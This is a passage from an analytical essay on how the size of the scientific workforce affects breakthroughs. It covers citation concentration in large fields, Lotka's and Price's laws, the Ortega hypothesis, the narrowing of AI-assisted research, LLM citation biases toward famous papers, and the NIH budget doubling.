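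Some papers make several minor methods obsolete while extending a major discovery. Averaging over all references classifies such a paper as disruptive, while the standard index usually classifies it as developing, and better data will not settle which is right. For conceptual breakthroughs, the major discovery seems more important than the minor methods, since a new framework has to change how a field understands its central problem. This favours the standard index on this point, despite its other faults.

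Evidence from Nobel Prizes is also mixed. Huang and Xie report that Nobel-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same decades and broad areas of science. Wu and colleagues found that disruptive papers by small teams were nearly three times as common among Nobel-winning papers as among others in the same journals. Both findings can be true, because a few papers with very long author lists can raise an average considerably, and Wu and colleagues counted only papers that the standard index rates as disruptive.

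None of these studies shows what would happen if a given team took on another member. Nobody assigned scientists to teams at random, and team size depends on the problem, the equipment and the money available. Leibel and Bornmann note that large teams are especially common in China, and that small teams may do well because they work in countries or institutions that support risky research. Huang and Xie also say their results do not estimate the effect of adding an author. An experiment could give similar teams the same budget and time, vary only the number of members, and have experts judge the results without knowing which team produced them.

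## Attention to new ideas in large fields

A new idea changes a field only if other researchers read it, take it seriously and build on it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this becomes less likely as a field grows. If they are right, adding researchers could produce more new ideas while making each one less likely to change the field.

Chu and Evans base their argument on how much a researcher can read. A researcher can keep up with a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year by looking at three a day, but would need to look at 274 a day in a field that publishes 100,000. Readers and reviewers therefore judge each new paper by how it relates to famous ones. A paper that relates to none of them is hard to place, so reviewers are less likely to accept it and other researchers are less likely to read or cite it. Authors respond by tying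 their work to famous papers and avoiding ideas that they can't connect to them. The most-cited papers, which Chu and Evans call the field's canon, then collect even more citations.

Chu and Evans think that crowding also stops new ideas from spreading gradually, through citations by a few specialists whose readers then find the ideas in the reference lists. They compare a field to a sandpile, using the theory of self-organised criticality mentioned earlier. If sand falls slowly, one grain can occasionally start an avalanche across the whole pile, but if it falls quickly, many small avalanches interfere with each other and none gets far. Similarly, new ideas that arrive together compete for the same readers, and each stays known only to a small group.

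### Citation patterns in small and large fields

The sandpile is only an analogy. Chu and Evans tested their theory's predictions about citations, rather than observing ideas compete, using 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and 1.8 billion citations. They treated each of the 241 subjects in Web of Science, such as oncology and applied physics, as a field and measured its size by the number of papers published in it each year.

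"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" measured inequality in citations with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper receives the same number of citations and 1 if a single paper receives them all. The coefficient reached about 0.5 in the largest fields. As electrical engineering grew from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the share of citations going to the top 1 percent of papers rose from 8.6 to 16.7 percent, while the share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7 percent to slightly above 20 percent.

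The table gives their estimates for other measures, based on trends fitted across fields.

| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the top-50 ranking in one year and the next | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to enter the top 0.1% (papers from 1980) | 9 years | under 1 year |
| Papers with a disruption score above zero | 49% | 13% |
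| Papers in the top 5% for disruption | 8.8% | 0.6% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the 50 most-cited papers kept the same order from one year to the next. The order is much more stable in large fields because their most-cited papers receive nearly as many citations each year as they did the year before. Papers just below the top 1 percent receive about 17 percent fewer citations each year, enough to halve their yearly citations in four years. In small fields, yearly citations to the top papers decline about as quickly as citations to the rest.

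A new paper's chance of reaching the top 0.1 percent also falls as its field grows. In large fields, the few papers that succeed do so almost at once, which does not look like gradual spread from reader to reader. However, few if any fields published 100,000 papers in 1980, so the figure of under a year for fields of that size is probably an extrapolation.

Chu and Evans confirmed all six of their predictions, which Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) describes as a strength of the study. But the predictions overlap. If the list of top papers rarely changes, for example, new papers have few chances to enter it.

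Chance could also explain part of the pattern. A paper that averages ten citations a year may get seven one year and thirteen the next, which could move it many places in the ranking. If a paper averages a thousand, its count will usually vary by only about 3 percent. The top papers in a large field have more citations each, so their order would be more stable even if researchers in small and large fields read the same way.

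Although a smaller percentage of papers are highly disruptive in larger fields, the number of such papers is higher. If 8.8 percent of the 1,000 papers a field publishes in a year are highly disruptive, it produces 88 of them. If 0.6 percent of 100,000 are, it produces 600. A hundred times as many papers therefore contain about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If the number of researchers grew in proportion to the number of papers, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. The true return may be higher, because large fields are mostly recent and their papers have long reference lists, which lower the disruption score.

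### Size, age and growth

Fields usually grow as they get older, so age could explain what looks like an effect of size. A young field may try many approaches until one works, and its success may then attract more researchers. In that case, the canon would cause the growth. Chu and Evans say in their supplement that they cannot rule this out directly. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021), a study of 72 fields on the preprint site arXiv, offers some support for this explanation, because it found that the most-cited work tends to come before a field peaks, perhaps because these early papers attract researchers.

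In the table, the correlation between successive top-50 rankings rises by about 0.25 for each tenfold increase in papers. To separate size from age, Chu and Evans compared each field with itself at different sizes and controlled for the calendar year. The rise was then 0.09, about as much as from 15 years of ageing, so nearly two-thirds of the apparent effect of size disappears.

Changes in how individual authors cite are better evidence that readers are overloaded. In electrical engineering, the same author's citations were about 2 percentage points more likely to go to the top 1 percent of most-cited papers when the field was ten times larger. The size of the field when authors entered it mattered far less. Even scientists who started when the field was smaller cited these papers more as it grew.

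A canon can also become more stable without overload. In *The Gerontocratization of Science*, Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024) simulated a literature in which citing habits never change and no paper is better than another. Each reference in a new paper has an 80 percent chance of going to a paper that already has citations, with the most-cited papers most likely to be chosen. Otherwise it goes to a recent paper that nobody has cited. The faster this literature grew, the more unequal citations became and the less the list of most-cited papers changed. The remaining citations were spread across so many new papers that few could catch up with those at the top.

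In this simulation, citations were more concentrated in a fast-growing literature than in a slow-growing one of the same size. If the same is true of real science, a sudden expansion would be especially bad for new ideas, but the field might recover once growth slowed. Houssard and colleagues do not estimate how much of the real trend comes from growth.

They also studied 16 real collections of papers from 1980 to 2019 and found that the lists of top papers became more stable. However, new papers received more citations in their first two years than before, and fewer went uncited. Longer reference lists could explain the increase, but the finding still counts against the idea that scientists simply ignore new work. The difficulty seems to be in getting from a few early citations to a place in the canon.

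### When the canon stays the same

Many of the most-cited papers describe methods, and a method can stay in use while a field's ideas change. A 1976 paper on measuring small amounts of protein has been the most-cited paper in molecular biology every year since 1982. Chu and Evans mention this example and accept that the field would be hard to call stagnant. Physics Today replies that the most-cited papers in one leading physics journal, *Applied Physics Letters*, are not about methods. This is a reasonable defence for applied physics, but it doesn't address biology.

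A canon may also be stable because it is correct. Physicists have kept general relativity for a century because it keeps passing tests, and a field that replaced its central theory every few years would probably be in trouble. Citations alone cannot show whether a field has found a good theory or is stuck with a bad one. They also may not reveal when scientists change their minds, because scientists often stop citing an idea once everyone accepts it and may keep citing an old paper out of habit after they no longer believe it.

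Much conceptual change may also happen within specialities. A subject with 100,000 papers a year could consist of a hundred specialities with 1,000 each, and a new idea could transform one of them without entering the top 50 for the whole subject. Chu and Evans say that testing this would require better ways to classify papers. They argue that the subjects they used match real journals and departments, which determine what students read and who gets promoted.

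Machine learning is a well-known example of a large field that changed its central idea. Artificial intelligence was among the ten largest fields in Chu and Evans's data, but the data end in 2014, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was still taking over. In a blog post about their paper, the physicist Steve Hsu (2021) names deep learning and CRISPR as exceptions to their argument. He thinks new tools can still spread quickly through a large field if one researcher or a small laboratory can easily check that they work.

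Deep learning fits this description well. Anyone with the same labelled images could train a neural network and see whether it made fewer mistakes than other methods, without first accepting a new theory of intelligence. The change was also thorough. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* that computer science papers became steadily more alike in vocabulary between 2015 and 2025, as the field concentrated on deep learning and generative AI.

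Large fields can therefore still adopt a new idea when researchers can easily test it. Hsu expects new theoretical ideas to struggle much more in large fields, because careers there depend more on social dynamics than on insight. That would particularly hinder conceptual breakthroughs, which often need years of work before anyone can test them decisively.

### Research that uses AI

AI could make these problems better or worse. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

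As a group, however, the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lay close together. In samples of papers, the distance from the centre to the farthest paper was 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers. Citations to AI papers were also more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 compared with 0.690 for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular topic without building on each other's results.

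Hao and colleagues found that research using AI concentrates where data are plentiful. They fear that the most important open questions have little data, in which case this concentration would be a problem for new concepts. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) also found that works using AI covered a narrower range of topics. In most fields, the share of works in the five most common topics was 20 percentage points higher among works that used AI than among those that didn't.

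Neither result establishes that AI has narrowed science as a whole. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the papers Hao and colleagues studied, and papers that share a family of methods would probably cover a narrower range of topics than all other papers, even if those methods didn't involve AI. A fairer test would compare AI papers with papers that share another family of methods, such as electron microscopy. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish causation. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI tends to be more novel, which is compatible with a narrower range of topics if the new work is concentrated in a few areas.

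Bekkerman and colleagues looked at the literature more broadly and found no general narrowing of topics after the arrival of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The range of topics in physics and mathematics stayed flat. Topics seemed to narrow in biology and medicine, but largely because journals added standard passages, such as those on licensing and authors' contributions. Computer science did narrow, starting years before LLMs arrived.

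### AI as a reader

Most of the AI in Hao and colleagues' data analysed scientific measurements rather than reading papers. AI that reads papers could remove the first obstacle Chu and Evans describe, because a language model can easily read 274 papers a day. But somebody must still decide which ideas deserve more experiments, computing power or thought, so new ideas would continue to compete with each other.

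The best evidence on AI search so far is mildly encouraging. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used records of 246 million visits to arXiv papers to study what changed after Bing added a chatbot in February 2023. Compared with people who arrived from Google, Bing users opened 26 percent more books, and the papers they opened were about two months newer and had fewer citations. Scientists who began writing with LLMs also cited slightly newer and less famous work. These differences are small, and Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused them. The data also predate tools that can search and read for long periods on their own.

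The same study found that scientists who adopted LLMs posted 36 percent more papers on arXiv and 60 percent more on a large social science site. Complex writing had previously been associated with a better chance of publication, but in papers written with LLMs it was associated with a worse one. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers who can no longer judge a paper by its prose may rely more on the author's reputation and institution. That would make it even harder for an unknown author to get attention for an unfamiliar idea.

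AI systems may also favour highly cited work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked which references from ten models were real. The real references had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that Tian and colleagues found that models also tend to recommend incremental research over highly disruptive research.

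Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested which papers AI models cite when signs of fame are hidden. They showed eleven models random sets of 30 real papers from one area of machine learning, with false authors and dates and no citation counts, and let them cite at most ten. The most popular tenth of the papers would have received 15.6 percent of the citations if the choices were random, but they received between 23 and 30 percent. Models from three companies largely preferred the same papers. Eight human experts who did part of the task showed no comparable preference for popular papers, though one of them did most of the work.

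When Alemohammad and colleagues removed the limit of ten, the models cited nearly everything and the concentration disappeared. Reading time could not have caused the concentration, since the models had every title and abstract. Their preference had an effect only when they had to choose. A large workforce of AI researchers would face such choices constantly, and if they shared the same preferences, when one of them passed over an idea, the rest probably would too.

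## How unequally scientists contribute

If a few people produce most of the important work, adding researchers might achieve little even when every new idea gets a fair reading. Scientific output has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few scientists account for much of the total. The effect of a larger workforce therefore depends on whether it includes more of these highly productive scientists or only more of the others.

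### Lotka's law and Price's law

The statistician Alfred Lotka measured this inequality in 1926. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, describe how he did it. He counted the papers of 6,891 chemists whose names began with A or B in an index for 1907–1916, and the contributions of 1,325 physicists in a history of physics up to 1900. In both groups, the number of authors fell roughly with the square of the number of papers:

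authors with n papers = authors with one paper ÷ n²

For every 100 authors who have written just one paper, about 25 have written two and one has written ten. About 61 percent of all authors write only one paper.

The physicists are more relevant here, because that history listed only outstanding contributions. Major contributions were apparently distributed about as unequally as ordinary papers. However, Lotka fitted his curve only to chemists with up to 30 papers and physicists with up to 17, because so few people had more. Those few accounted for 17 percent of the chemistry papers and 13 percent of the physics contributions, so the law is least certain for the most prolific scientists, who matter most here. The most prolific was the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, with 346 papers, though Lotka credited joint papers only to the senior author.

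Later tests of Lotka's law have given mixed results about the exact shape of the inequality, but the inequality itself is not in doubt. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) lists studies that confirmed the law for dentistry and international business, and others that rejected it for library science and for nutrition research in Bangladesh. Nicholls (1989), in *Bibliometric modeling processes and the empirical validity of Lotka's Law*, judged most such tests inconclusive because they used different methods.

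In 1963 Price proposed a simpler rule, that half of all papers come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total. *Price and Rousseau* says the rule is sometimes called Rousseau's law because Jean-Jacques Rousseau had said something similar about the size of a governing elite. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) says that Price's law can be derived from Lotka's. The derivation works only if there is no limit to how much one person can write. Lotka's law gives the most productive author about 60 papers in a field of 100 authors, which is possible, but about 6,000 in a field of 10,000, which is implausible.

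The table shows how many authors write half the papers under each law. The last column limits everyone to Abderhalden's 346 papers.

| Authors in the field | Price's law | Lotka's law without a limit | Lotka's law with a limit of 346 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 10 | about 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 100 | about 420 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 42,000 |

The two laws agree for a small field but not for a large one, where any realistic limit makes output much less concentrated than Price expected. *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) points out a related problem with Price's law, which stops holding when the group of authors grows. Suppose a hundred similar fields have 100 authors each, and ten people in each field write half of its papers. Those 1,000 people then write half the papers in all the fields together, but Price's law predicts that 100 of the 10,000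 authors would.

The evidence is also against Price's law. Wolfgang Glänzel and András Schubert formulated the law exactly in *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's “square root law”* (1985) and found no evidence that it describes how much scientists publish. In *A characterization of distributions which satisfy Price's Law* (1986), Egghe and Rousseau showed that two other standard models of unequal output can satisfy the law only approximately.

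More recent figures, cited in Nintil's blog post *Newton hypothesis*, support the same conclusion. John Ioannidis and colleagues counted 15 million scientists who published something between 1996 and 2011. The 150,000 who published every year, presumably including nearly all of the most prolific, accounted for only 40 percent of the papers, whereas Price's law predicts that about 3,900 scientists would have written half. The same 150,000 accounted for 87 percent of papers with more than 1,000 citations, so influential work was much more concentrated than ordinary work. This partly reflects teamwork, because a paper with ten authors counts toward the group's share if even one of them belongs to it.

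### Price's claim about eminent scientists

Price's second claim matters more for the value of a larger workforce. He argued that the number of eminent scientists grows only as the square root of the total number of scientists. A hundred times as many scientists would include only ten times as many eminent ones.

Price's evidence was a comparison of growth rates, and The New York Review of Books noted that he relied entirely on statistics, including graphs of the number of distinguished scientists. *Little Science, Big Science* gives a doubling time of about 20 years for important physicists and important discoveries, compared with 10 to 15 years for most measures of the size of science. If scientists double every 10 years and eminent scientists every 20, eminent scientists do grow as the square root of the total. But if scientists double every 15 years, eminent scientists grow as the total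 to the power of 0.75, and a hundredfold increase in scientists brings about 32 times as many eminent ones. Lists of important people, like lists of discoveries, are also least reliable for recent years. In their foreword to the book, Merton and Garfield remark that Price liked to speak of "laws" where others would have spoken of hypotheses.

His law about papers does not support this claim either, because it describes how much the most productive people write, not how many people reach a given standard of eminence. Under Lotka's law, about 6 percent of authors write at least ten papers whether the field has 1,000 authors or a million, so the number who do so grows in proportion to the field.

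Stephen Cole and G. S. Meyer tested Price's claim in *Little science, big science revisited* (1985). American physics departments hired many more new assistant professors in the early 1960s, and then many fewer. Price's claim implied that a smaller share of the large cohorts would do good work. But the share whose work received at least one citation within three years stayed roughly constant. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of capable scientists grows in proportion to the number who enter science.

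But one citation is a very low standard. According to Nintil, 45 percent of the physicists hired between 1963 and 1965 received no citations in eleven years, and only a quarter received five or more in any one of the four periods Cole and Meyer examined. The study counted only work in the two leading American physics journals, which raises the standard somewhat, but it is still far below eminence. The result is good evidence that departments had not run out of competent physicists, but weak evidence of how many could make a breakthrough.

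### The best of a larger pool

Whether Price was right depends mainly on how able the newcomers to a field are. Suppose a field has 10,000 scientists, and one in 1,000 is capable of a breakthrough, or ten people in all. If the field grows a hundredfold and the newcomers are just as able, it will have 1,000 such people. If only one newcomer in 10,000 is capable of a breakthrough, it will have about 109, close to the tenfold increase that Price predicted.

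The newcomers would not have to be much worse on average for this to happen. If ability follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights, someone at the level of the top one in 1,000 is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average. In a group whose average is 0.63 standard deviations lower, people at that level are a tenth as common. Lower motivation could have the same effect. A study of ordinary competence, like Cole and Meyer's, could easily miss such a difference.

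If the quality of contributions follows a power law, the share with quality above x falls as 1/x^a, where a smaller a means a heavier tail. The quality of the best of N contributions then typically grows as N^(1/a). Under Lotka's law, the number of authors with exactly n papers falls as 1/n^2, so the number with at least n falls roughly as 1/n, which corresponds to a = 1.

| Distribution | Effect of a hundredfold increase on the best contribution |
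|---|---|
| Power law, a = 1 | 100 times as large |
| Power law, a = 2 | 10 times as large |
| Power law, a = 3 | 4.6 times as large |
| Log-normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale | 2.8 times as large |
| Normal | about one standard deviation higher |

On an IQ scale, for example, the best of 10,000 people would typically score about 156, and the best of a million about 171.

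The evidence does not settle which row describes science. The physicist William Shockley (1957) studied publications and patents at laboratories including Los Alamos and Brookhaven, and found a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. He suggested that research requires several abilities whose effects multiply, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and finishing the paper. Someone 50 percent better at each of eight such tasks would produce about 25 times as much. Log-normal and power-law distributions can look very similar except among the few most productive people, whom Lotka left out.

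These studies also count papers or patents, and nobody has a way to measure the importance of an idea. Shockley cites evidence that the scientists who publish most also tend to be the most eminent, so counts have some meaning, but they cannot measure how much more important the best idea is than the tenth best.

A large workforce can help a field find a new concept even if the distribution of ability has a thin tail. Suppose only one researcher in a million is able to find the concept. A field of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of containing such a person, and a field of a million has about a 63 percent chance. The best researcher in the larger field may be only slightly more able than the best in the smaller one, but that difference could decide whether anyone finds the concept.

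### Whether ordinary scientists matter

If breakthroughs depend on many ordinary scientists, counting only the most able people underestimates what a larger workforce contributes. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre" (translation quoted by The Spectator, 1972). Sociologists call this view the Ortega hypothesis. The opposing view, that great scientists mainly build on other great scientists' work, is called the Newton hypothesis, after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants.

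The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested Ortega's view in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). According to Nintil, they took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and checked whose work it cited. Researchers at nine leading departments made up 21 percent of all physicists but received 60 percent of the citations. Those with at least one award or other honour made up 26 percent and received 70 percent. Less important papers also relied mostly on the work of eminent scientists. The Coles tentatively concluded that physics could advance just as fast with far fewer people, provided the cuts did not drive the most talented students into other careers.

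They accepted that important papers cite some work by ordinary scientists, but argued that others could have done that work. Murray Gell-Mann, who proposed quarks, would be much harder to replace than the author of a minor paper he cited. This is a good argument that any one of these ordinary scientists could leave without much harm, but it does not show that most of them could leave at once. If a hundred people can make a measurement, each is replaceable, but someone still has to make it.

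Critics also questioned whether citations show what a scientist relied on. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts argued that reference lists leave out much of what influenced a paper. An author may cite a paper that brings together ten earlier results without citing any of the ten, and Einstein's early papers cited almost nobody. Nintil replies that modern papers leave out much less, and that adding the missing references would probably favour famous work even more, but concedes that this is untested.

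Evidence also suggests that scientists cite papers they have not read. *Secondary and Tertiary Citing* (Hoerman and Nowicke, 1995) traced citation errors through the literature on the Ortega hypothesis itself. Authors had repeated one another's errors, which suggests they copied references without checking the originals. Such copying would make well-known papers look more useful than they were.

The largest test is *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010), which grouped about 868,000 papers from 2003, and the papers they cited, by number of citations. In all four broad areas of science, papers in the top 1 percent cited other top papers more often than less cited papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences, but much smaller in the physical sciences and especially the social sciences. To check whether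 authors were just citing famous work, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the test using only references published in 2002, which were too recent for anyone to know which would become famous, and got similar results.

This supports the Newton hypothesis as a description of citations, but popular topics could produce the same pattern. If thousands of people work on one disease, the leading papers on it will cite one another and receive many citations, while equally good work on a rare disease receives few. Using recent references does not remove this problem, because authors already know which topics are popular. Bornmann and colleagues also found that the top papers cited a notable amount of medium-impact work, and they say nobody knows whether the advances would have been possible without it. Citations also miss most technical help, which matters because Ortega was writing about experimental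 science. For example, general relativity explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already established, whether or not Einstein cited them.

The dispute also matters less than it first appears when judging the effect of headcount. Even if 1 percent of scientists make all the important advances, doubling the workforce doubles the number of such scientists, as long as the newcomers are equally able. Stephen Cole came to a similar view, writing with Meyer in 1985 that the evidence did not support the earlier suggestion that science could shrink without slowing down.

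### Ability, luck and reputation

Scientists could also differ greatly in success without differing much in ability. Price showed in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) that an inverse-square law can arise when each success makes the next one more likely. Someone who publishes a good early paper may get a better job and more students, and then publish more. If this explains most of the inequality, many ordinary scientists could have done what the leaders did. But hiring more scientists might not produce more leaders, because the new hires would compete for the same laboratories and grants.

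Tests of whether reputation alone attracts citations have found only modest effects. In a study described by Nintil, Pierre Azoulay and others examined biomedical researchers who won generous support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Winning could not have improved papers they had already published, so any extra citations to those papers would come from prestige. Papers from the year before the award received about three extra citations, falling to one after ten years, and older papers received none. These researchers were already successful, though, so the study cannot show how much luck had helped them earlier in their careers.

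Opportunities seem to accumulate faster than citations. In a Dutch programme for young scientists, those who won a grant received about three times as much funding over the next eight years as those who did not, and were twice as likely to become full professors. Even those who narrowly won received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly missed out, although according to Nintil the two groups did not differ in citations. The extra support may therefore have gone to people who were no better than those who missed out.

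People who think very few scientists make breakthroughs disagree about whether this is because few have the ability. Nintil quotes Donald Braben, who ran a funding programme for unconventional research and estimated that about 300 scientists transformed their fields in the twentieth century. Braben believed that almost any serious researcher could make a great discovery at some point, but that few are ready to take the risk at any one time. The physicist Lee Smolin wanted to fund every theorist pursuing an independent approach to quantum gravity and quantum theory, and thought there were perhaps two dozen. If Braben is right, giving existing scientists more freedom might produce more breakthroughs than hiring new ones.

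### Unused talent

Two studies suggest that science does not already employ nearly everyone capable of a breakthrough, in which case it could grow further without having to rely on less able people.

Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked the patent records of about 1.2 million American inventors to tax records. Children of parents in the top 1 percent by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median. In data from New York City schools, differences in mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between richer and poorer children. Children who grew up around inventors were more likely to become inventors, often in the same kind of technology. Bell and colleagues called people who might have invented something but never did "lost Einsteins". They estimated that the United States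 would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families.

This is strong evidence of unused talent for invention, but most patents are far from breakthroughs, and early test scores measure only part of a child's ability and interest.

Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule (2020) studied people with much rarer ability, the 4,711 contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiads from 1981 to 2000. Each additional point, out of 42, was associated with about 2.6 percent more mathematics publications and 4.5 percent more citations later in life. But contestants from low-income countries published 34 percent less and received 56 percent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. Many probably lacked good universities or research jobs, though some may have done valuable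 work outside mathematics.

Agarwal and Gaule found that Olympiad gold medallists were about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics programmes. The contest evidently measures some of the ability that the best research requires, and many people with that ability do little research. But a high score does not prove that someone can find a new concept, because Olympiad problems have known solutions.

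The number of scientists could therefore probably grow severalfold without lowering their average ability, if science recruited the people it now misses. But about one person in a thousand is a researcher today, so a hundredfold increase would make one person in ten a researcher, and many of them would almost certainly have less ability or interest than today's scientists.

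## What happened when research expanded suddenly

Most recorded growth in science was gradual, at a few percent a year. Bloom and colleagues suspected that the duplication penalty would be larger in a sudden expansion, but they could not test this with their data. A few episodes in American history come closer to a test. Around 2000, the United States doubled its spending on medical research within five years. Groups of distinguished scientists also arrived at short notice from Nazi Germany in the 1930s and from the former Soviet Union in the 1990s.

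### A budget that doubled in five years

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's main agency for medical research. About four-fifths of its budget goes to universities, hospitals and other institutions, where it supports the work of more than 300,000 people. In 1998 members of both parties in Congress wanted to double the budget over ten years, and the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. The figures below are from the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). The last column adjusts for the rising cost of research staff, supplies and equipment.

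| Budget year | Budget | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $13.7 billion | $29.9 billion |
| 1999 | $15.6 billion | $33.1 billion |
| 2000 | $17.8 billion | $36.5 billion |
| 2001 | $20.5 billion | $40.5 billion |
| 2002 | $23.3 billion | $44.6 billion |
| 2003 | $27.2 billion | $50.2 billion |
| 2004 | $28.0 billion | $50.0 billion |
| 2005 | $28.6 billion | $49.1 billion |
| 2006 | $28.6 billion | $46.8 billion |
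| 2007 | $29.2 billion | $46.1 billion |
| 2015 | $30.3 billion | $39.0 billion |
| 2023 | $47.7 billion | $49.4 billion |
| 2026 | $47.5 billion | $45.1 billion |

After inflation, the NIH budget rose by 68 percent in five years. By 2015 it had lost more than half of that gain, and it has never returned to its 2003 level. These figures leave out emergency money, such as the more than $10 billion that the NIH received in 2009 to stimulate the economy.

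Academic medical centres grew during the doubling and hired many young researchers on "soft money", salaries that last only as long as the grants behind them. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) traces what happened next through the R01, the NIH's main grant for a single scientist's project. Young scientists usually need to win one to run a laboratory. The next table combines first-time and experienced applicants for R01s and equivalent grants.

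| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,327 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate | 31% | 30% | 21% |

The number of awards rose by only 18 percent while the NIH budget doubled. In 2006 the NIH made fewer awards than in 1998, although its budget was still 57 percent larger after inflation. Part of the money went into bigger grants. The average award for a new project rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003, an increase of roughly 30 percent after inflation. Grants also run for several years, so when the budget stopped growing, much of it was already committed to earlier awards.

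Applications kept rising after awards began to fall. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a model in which each scientist wants one grant and can submit up to two proposals. The best scientists submit one proposal and expect to win when grants are plentiful, but some of them add a second as insurance when grants become scarce, so the agency receives more proposals just as it has less to give. The share of successful new projects that won with their original proposal fell from 55 percent in 1997 to 28 percent in 2007. The other applicants had to revise and resubmit, which could delay a project by about a year. Scientists both wrote and reviewed these extra proposals, which took time away from research.

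The end of the doubling was probably not the only cause. The National Science Foundation, which funds most other basic science at American universities, had no such boom, but its success rate fell from 30 percent in 1997 to 21 percent in 2006. It had decided to give larger grants, partly so that scientists would spend less time writing proposals. The larger grants attracted more applicants, and the average number of proposals a winner submitted rose from 1.7 to 2.2.

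### Too many trainees

Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers (postdocs) do much of the hands-on work in American biomedical laboratories, and laboratories with more money hire more of them. Postdocs have a doctorate and hold a temporary post under a senior scientist. During the doubling, the number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18 percent and the number of full-time senior faculty in the life sciences grew by 13 percent. Neither number grew after 2003. Much of the increase in postdocs came from foreign-born scientists, about half of whom had trained abroad.

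Most of the surplus of postdocs existed before the doubling. The life sciences had 0.54 postdocs for every tenured faculty member in 1987 and 0.77 in 1999, and Freeman and Van Reenen say the situation changed little during the doubling. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs, but by the 2000s no more than 20 to 30 percent could expect a position in academic research. The doubling added people to a system that already trained far more scientists than it could employ, and it did not reverse the rise in the age at which scientists got their first grant.

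A rapid expansion would have left too many trainees even if Congress had kept the budget at its peak after inflation. Freeman and Van Reenen show why with a standard equation for investment:

scientists this year = new scientists + (1 − share who leave) × scientists last year

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5 percent leave each year, so it needs 50 new ones a year to stay the same size. To grow to 2,000 over five years, adding 200 each year, it must recruit 250 people in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that it needs only 100 a year, a drop of about two-thirds. If the field takes twenty years to double, recruitment peaks at about 148 a year and then falls by only about a third.

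They also assume that disruption rises faster than growth, so opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If each year's disruption rises with the square of that year's growth, doubling the field in five years causes four times as much total disruption as doubling it in twenty. They conclude that governments should expand research gradually. That seems sensible for a permanent research system, but gradual expansion also delays whatever the additional scientists would have discovered, and a government that needs results soon might reasonably accept the extra disruption.

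AI systems that do research would avoid part of this problem, because a developer can copy a trained system and later switch the copies off without ending anyone's career. Reviewing would still be a problem if people had to judge the results.

### What the money bought

Most of the scientific community believes the doubling greatly increased the rate of biomedical discovery, according to Freeman and Van Reenen, who found it hard to produce clear evidence of this. The number of biomedical publications from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. Biology and medicine received a growing share of the nation's basic research budget, but their share of its scientific articles hardly changed between 1995 and 2005. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, says the doubling did not appear to produce "a dramatic outpouring of high-quality research".

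These counts may have come too early. A grant awarded in 2002 might still lead to papers in 2007 or later, after the data on articles end. The counts also weight all papers equally, so they would not show an improvement in quality, as Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge.

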